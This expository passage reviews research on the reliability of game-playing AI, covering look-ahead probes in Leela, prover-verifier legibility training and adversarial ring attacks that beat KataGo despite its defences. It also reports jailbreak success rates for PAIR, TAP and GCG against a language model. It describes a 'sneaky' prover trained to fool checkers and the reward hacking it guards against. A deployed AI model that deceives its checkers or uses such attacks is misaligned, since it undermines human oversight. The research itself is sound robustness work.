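Jenner and colleagues also studied attention, which this kind of network uses to pass information between squares. When they removed a single connection between the squares where the first and third moves would land, the network became much less likely to choose the correct move. Finally, they trained a probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, which shows that the network contains information about that move. The interventions show that this information affects the network's choice.

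This is better evidence about the computation than McGrath and colleagues' probes could provide, but it is incomplete. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the exact algorithm. They studied one line of play at a time, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Because they selected puzzles that favour look-ahead, they also could not say how often it matters in ordinary positions. McGrath and colleagues had pointed out that interventions in general can give misleading results, because changing activations by hand can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

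In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar internal mechanisms for different distances. He also found evidence that it considers several lines of play. How far the network looks ahead and how strongly this affects its move vary a lot between positions.

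Even a network that finds the right line may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer ranks the solution first but the final output ranks another move higher. The study repeated Jenner and colleagues' interventions on these puzzles and concludes that look-ahead works, but that learned preferences for certain kinds of move override it later in the network.

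This result shows that researchers can explain a computation without knowing the system's limits. Someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism might reasonably expect Leela's network to solve any puzzle within the mechanism's range. To predict where the network fails, researchers also need to know what can override look-ahead, and when.

### Rewarding solutions that are easy to check

All these methods start with a finished network. Developers can also reward clarity during training, which the loops described so far usually don't do. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school-level mathematics problems with known answers.

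Their loop trains two provers, which write solutions, and a verifier, a much smaller language model that learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct, while the "sneaky" prover earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct. Training alternates between the verifier and the provers, so the verifier keeps learning from the sneaky prover's latest solutions.

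Suppose the helpful prover finds two correct solutions to a problem. The verifier gives a score of 0.4 to the one that skips several steps and 0.9 to the one that shows every step. A reward based only on the answer would be the same for both. If the reward for a correct solution is the verifier's score, training favours the clearer one. The verifier's small size matters because a stronger model could fill in the missing steps and would be less likely to score the longer solution higher.

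The sneaky prover prevents an easy form of reward hacking. Without it, the helpful prover might learn a confident style that the verifier accepts whether or not the mathematics is right. When the sneaky prover writes wrong solutions in that style, the verifier learns to judge solutions by something else.

Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, although no person had taken part in it. When the researchers trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. These results suggest that solutions that are clear to a small model can also be clear to people, at least in simple mathematics.

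People also became worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training that makes solutions clearer also makes the model better at deceiving the people who check its work. Developers would release the model only in its helpful role, but they would have to be sure that it stays in that role.

Training for solutions the verifier could check improved accuracy roughly half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how the system is used. A system that makes slightly more errors may do less harm if people can recognise them.

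Prover-verifier training helps readers follow why an answer is right, but it doesn't explain the network's computation, because the network may have reached the answer in a different way from the one it wrote down. Training also requires known answers, both to reward the provers and to teach the verifier. For problems whose answers nobody knows, developers would have to rely on what the verifier had learned from easier problems.

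## Weaknesses that self-play leaves undetected

People can check a single answer when the solution is clear, but they can't learn from it which problems the system will get wrong. A long record of success may not reveal this either. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, yet researchers have trained a program that beats it in more than 97% of games but loses to human amateurs.

### Why self-play can miss a weakness

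Self-play trains a program on the positions that it and its copies reach. If a program loses whenever a certain kind of position comes up, but such positions occur in only one self-play game in 100,000, those losses have almost no effect on training. An opponent that can bring about such a position in 95% of games will win at least 95% of them.

In self-play, a Go program's opponent is a copy that shares its mistakes, so it is unlikely to expose them. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, the copy does too, and plays elsewhere instead of trying to capture the group. The random noise in self-play makes the program try unusual single moves, but it would rarely produce the long series of moves needed to set up such a capture.

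A program that played an exact Nash equilibrium strategy would not have this problem, because in a zero-sum game such a strategy limits what any opponent can gain. The exploitability of a policy *π* measures how far it falls short of that:

*E*(*π*) = max_π′ *u*(*π*′, *π*) − *v*\*.

Here *u*(*π*′, *π*) is the average result that an opponent *π*′ gets against *π*, and *v*\* is the result it would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, *v*\* is 0. An opponent that wins 97.3% of its games scores 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so the exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1, and higher if a better opponent exists.

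Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play, such as fictitious play, provably converge to an equilibrium. KataGo's training instead improves one network in small steps, using a tiny share of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² positions. It can stop finding improvements even though a strategy that beats the network exists.

Other programs have turned out to be weaker than their results suggested. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites a study of Awari, a board game for which researchers have a database of perfect play. Two top programs thought to be almost perfect chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. Modern Go programs all failed on one classic problem. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by training a network on that problem alone for a week.

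### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses by training an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could place stones or pass, like any player. During training and play, it could also ask KataGo's network how it would respond to any position, but it could not read the network's parameters. The method has four main parts:

1. Give the attacker a new network with random parameters, so that it does not start out playing like KataGo.
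2. Have it search ahead as AlphaZero does, but take the opponent's moves in the search from KataGo's network instead of its own.
3. Train it only on positions where it is the attacker's turn, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.
4. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo, and switch to later versions and deeper searches as the attacker's win rate rises.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against the strongest KataGo network of the time when that network played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules KataGo used, the game ends when both players pass, and stones left on the board count even if the opponent could easily have captured them. KataGo passed without removing the attacker's stray stones, so it got no points for the territory around them. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

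Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The team trained a second attacker against the protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation, and it found a much more serious weakness. The second attacker also worked against KataGo without the rule, as the next table shows.

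| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker ran only 600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations per move, and at 10 million it can take over an hour to choose a move on a good home computer. More search seems to help KataGo, although the drop in the attacker's win rate from 82% to 72% could be chance with so few games.

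The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues expected such cycles to become rarer near the top level of a game. They may still be right about ordinary players, because the attacker's strategy came from a search for anything that would beat one particular program.

### The encircled groups

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The attacker first builds a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo usually has several chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until one move before the capture.

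A game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows how slowly this can happen. A later version of KataGo, running 65,536 simulations per move, had loosely surrounded the attacker's group by move 98. It could still have saved its ring at move 210 but did not, and the attacker captured the ring seven moves later.

*Go has been un-solved* describes Wu's theory that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups with branches but fails for rings. Suppose each stone passes its count to its neighbours, which add their own. The count stops at the end of a branch, but around a ring it can return to where it started, so the network might count four liberties as eight. The article argues that this is probably not the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replies that KataGo fails specifically when there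 is a large ring, so the ring must matter.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activations were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few parts of the 26th differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same parts. These findings locate some of the problem but do not explain the faulty calculation.

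A person can learn the strategy. One of Wang's coauthors, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would normally be almost certain to beat any opponent.

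Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other programs trained by self-play, share KataGo's weakness. The same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. According to a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, these programs misjudge the same final positions, but the attacker had memorised move sequences that suited KataGo. Human players were more flexible and used the strategy successfully against both programs.

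### Three attempted defences

Wu's team began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022, at first starting 0.08% of self-play games from them. The original attacker soon stopped working and won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 simulations per move, still using rings but in a slightly different way.

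*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. By then, KataGo's team had added more ring positions, increasing them to a few tenths of a percent of the starting positions.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained against.

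For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points first, which might have made large rings hard to recognise, while a vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that the new network played at the level of the best humans when it used 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

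New attackers beat all three.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| More positions added, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a tenth round of attack training | 65,536 | 42% |
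| Same network | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same network and attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. This lets the attacker save a group that should have died. The mistake is surprising because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids.

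The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but almost none at 4,096, and further training did not help. Pelrine could use the gift attack when KataGo ran a single simulation per move, but his attempts at 256 and 512 failed. He needed more than 20 tries to copy one of the new ring attacks. The larger ring was easier, and he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations after two failures.

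A person sees little difference between the rings and can learn one general rule for defending against them, but KataGo evidently did not learn that rule from the examples. Because the transformer failed too, the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause, although both designs could have learned the same faulty way of counting.

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may have little incentive to explore. But they accept that deep learning in general could be responsible. Image classifiers, which learn from fixed labels, also make serious mistakes when someone slightly alters a picture to fool them. A stronger test would be to attack an equally good Go program trained without self-play, but Tseng and colleagues did not have one.

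### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve by ordinary measures. By April 2026, its training site had recorded more than 93 million training games, with new networks released that March and April. The networks are rated only on matches against each other, which may inflate the ratings slightly, according to the site. A weakness that all the networks share might not lower their ratings at all.

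In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) quotes him as saying that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible. He told The Korea Times afterwards (*Humans strike back*, 2026) that he still could not be sure of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones to play the current KataGo evenly.

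The press accounts describe Shin's deciding game as solid territorial play, not a ring attack. The match therefore provides evidence about KataGo's normal strength but very little about its worst-case reliability. Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win, whereas Pelrine had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones.

Researchers do not appear to have published a test of a new attacker trained against a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. The Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the positions where Go programs still struggle, but it does not measure this weakness.

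Recent changes may have helped. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) and the previous year's release notes do not list a fix for rings, though these notes mostly cover software rather than training positions. In August 2026, KataGo released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says they misread complicated fights less often, but AI Sensei sells analysis that uses them and reports no test with a trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable, so the new design alone is not a good reason to think the problem is gone.

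### Average strength and worst-case reliability

A program can be strong on average against the opponents it usually meets and still have poor worst-case reliability, which depends on the opponent that does best against it, however rare. The gap between the two was large for KataGo. Go players had used it since 2019, many of them to study their own games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their work. Years of ordinary use therefore gave little evidence of how KataGo would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

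One reply is that the attacker had the unusual advantage of playing as many games as it needed against an opponent that never changed. Few human champions would do well under those conditions. The attack on rings took 2,223 GPU-days of computation, and continuing to train the attacker until it beat the May 2023 network took another 1,155. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would require an impractical amount of computation.

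This reply is weaker once an attack is known. Pelrine needed game records but not a cluster of processors, and other people have since used rings against several programs. An attacker can also practise on a public program and then use what works against a private one. A program that kept learning during its matches would be harder to exploit, but most systems stop learning after release.

The other hope is more varied training. Defending against one known attack takes little computation, so training against enough different attacks might close the gaps. Finding those attacks takes much more. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, and after facing nine varieties of ring, KataGo still could not handle a tenth. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of finding attacks, or populations of opponents like those in PSRO,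 but nobody has yet shown that either would protect a top Go program.

### What Go can show about other systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest places to build a reliable system. The rules are exact, an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves each turn, and the program already plays far better than people. If simple defences fail there, they may well fail in less controlled settings.

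But the Go results cannot show how common such weaknesses are elsewhere. Nearly all the successful attacks used one kind of position, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The attacks' win rates also come from games against a determined attacker, so they do not predict how often a system would fail in normal use.

Language models offer a more direct test. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained one model to write prompts that draw out harmful answers and another to resist them. It then tried three established attack methods, which adapt their prompts to the target model.

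| Attack method | Success against the original model | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

Training with an opponent clearly helped here, but it left gaps. The model was best at resisting PAIR and TAP, which write the kind of readable prompts that the training mainly targeted. Against GCG, an earlier defence did slightly better, holding the attacker to a 23.4% success rate. None of these attacks is as demanding a test as training a new attacker for weeks against the finished model, which is how the Go researchers broke their own defences.

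Tests of a self-driving policy can miss failures if nothing in the test is trying to cause them. In their longer test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues surrounded their driving policy with cautious copies of itself. An attacker could instead be trained to search for traffic that makes the policy crash. The policy's builders would then have to judge which of those crashes real drivers might cause, a question that does not arise in Go, where an opponent may play any legal move.
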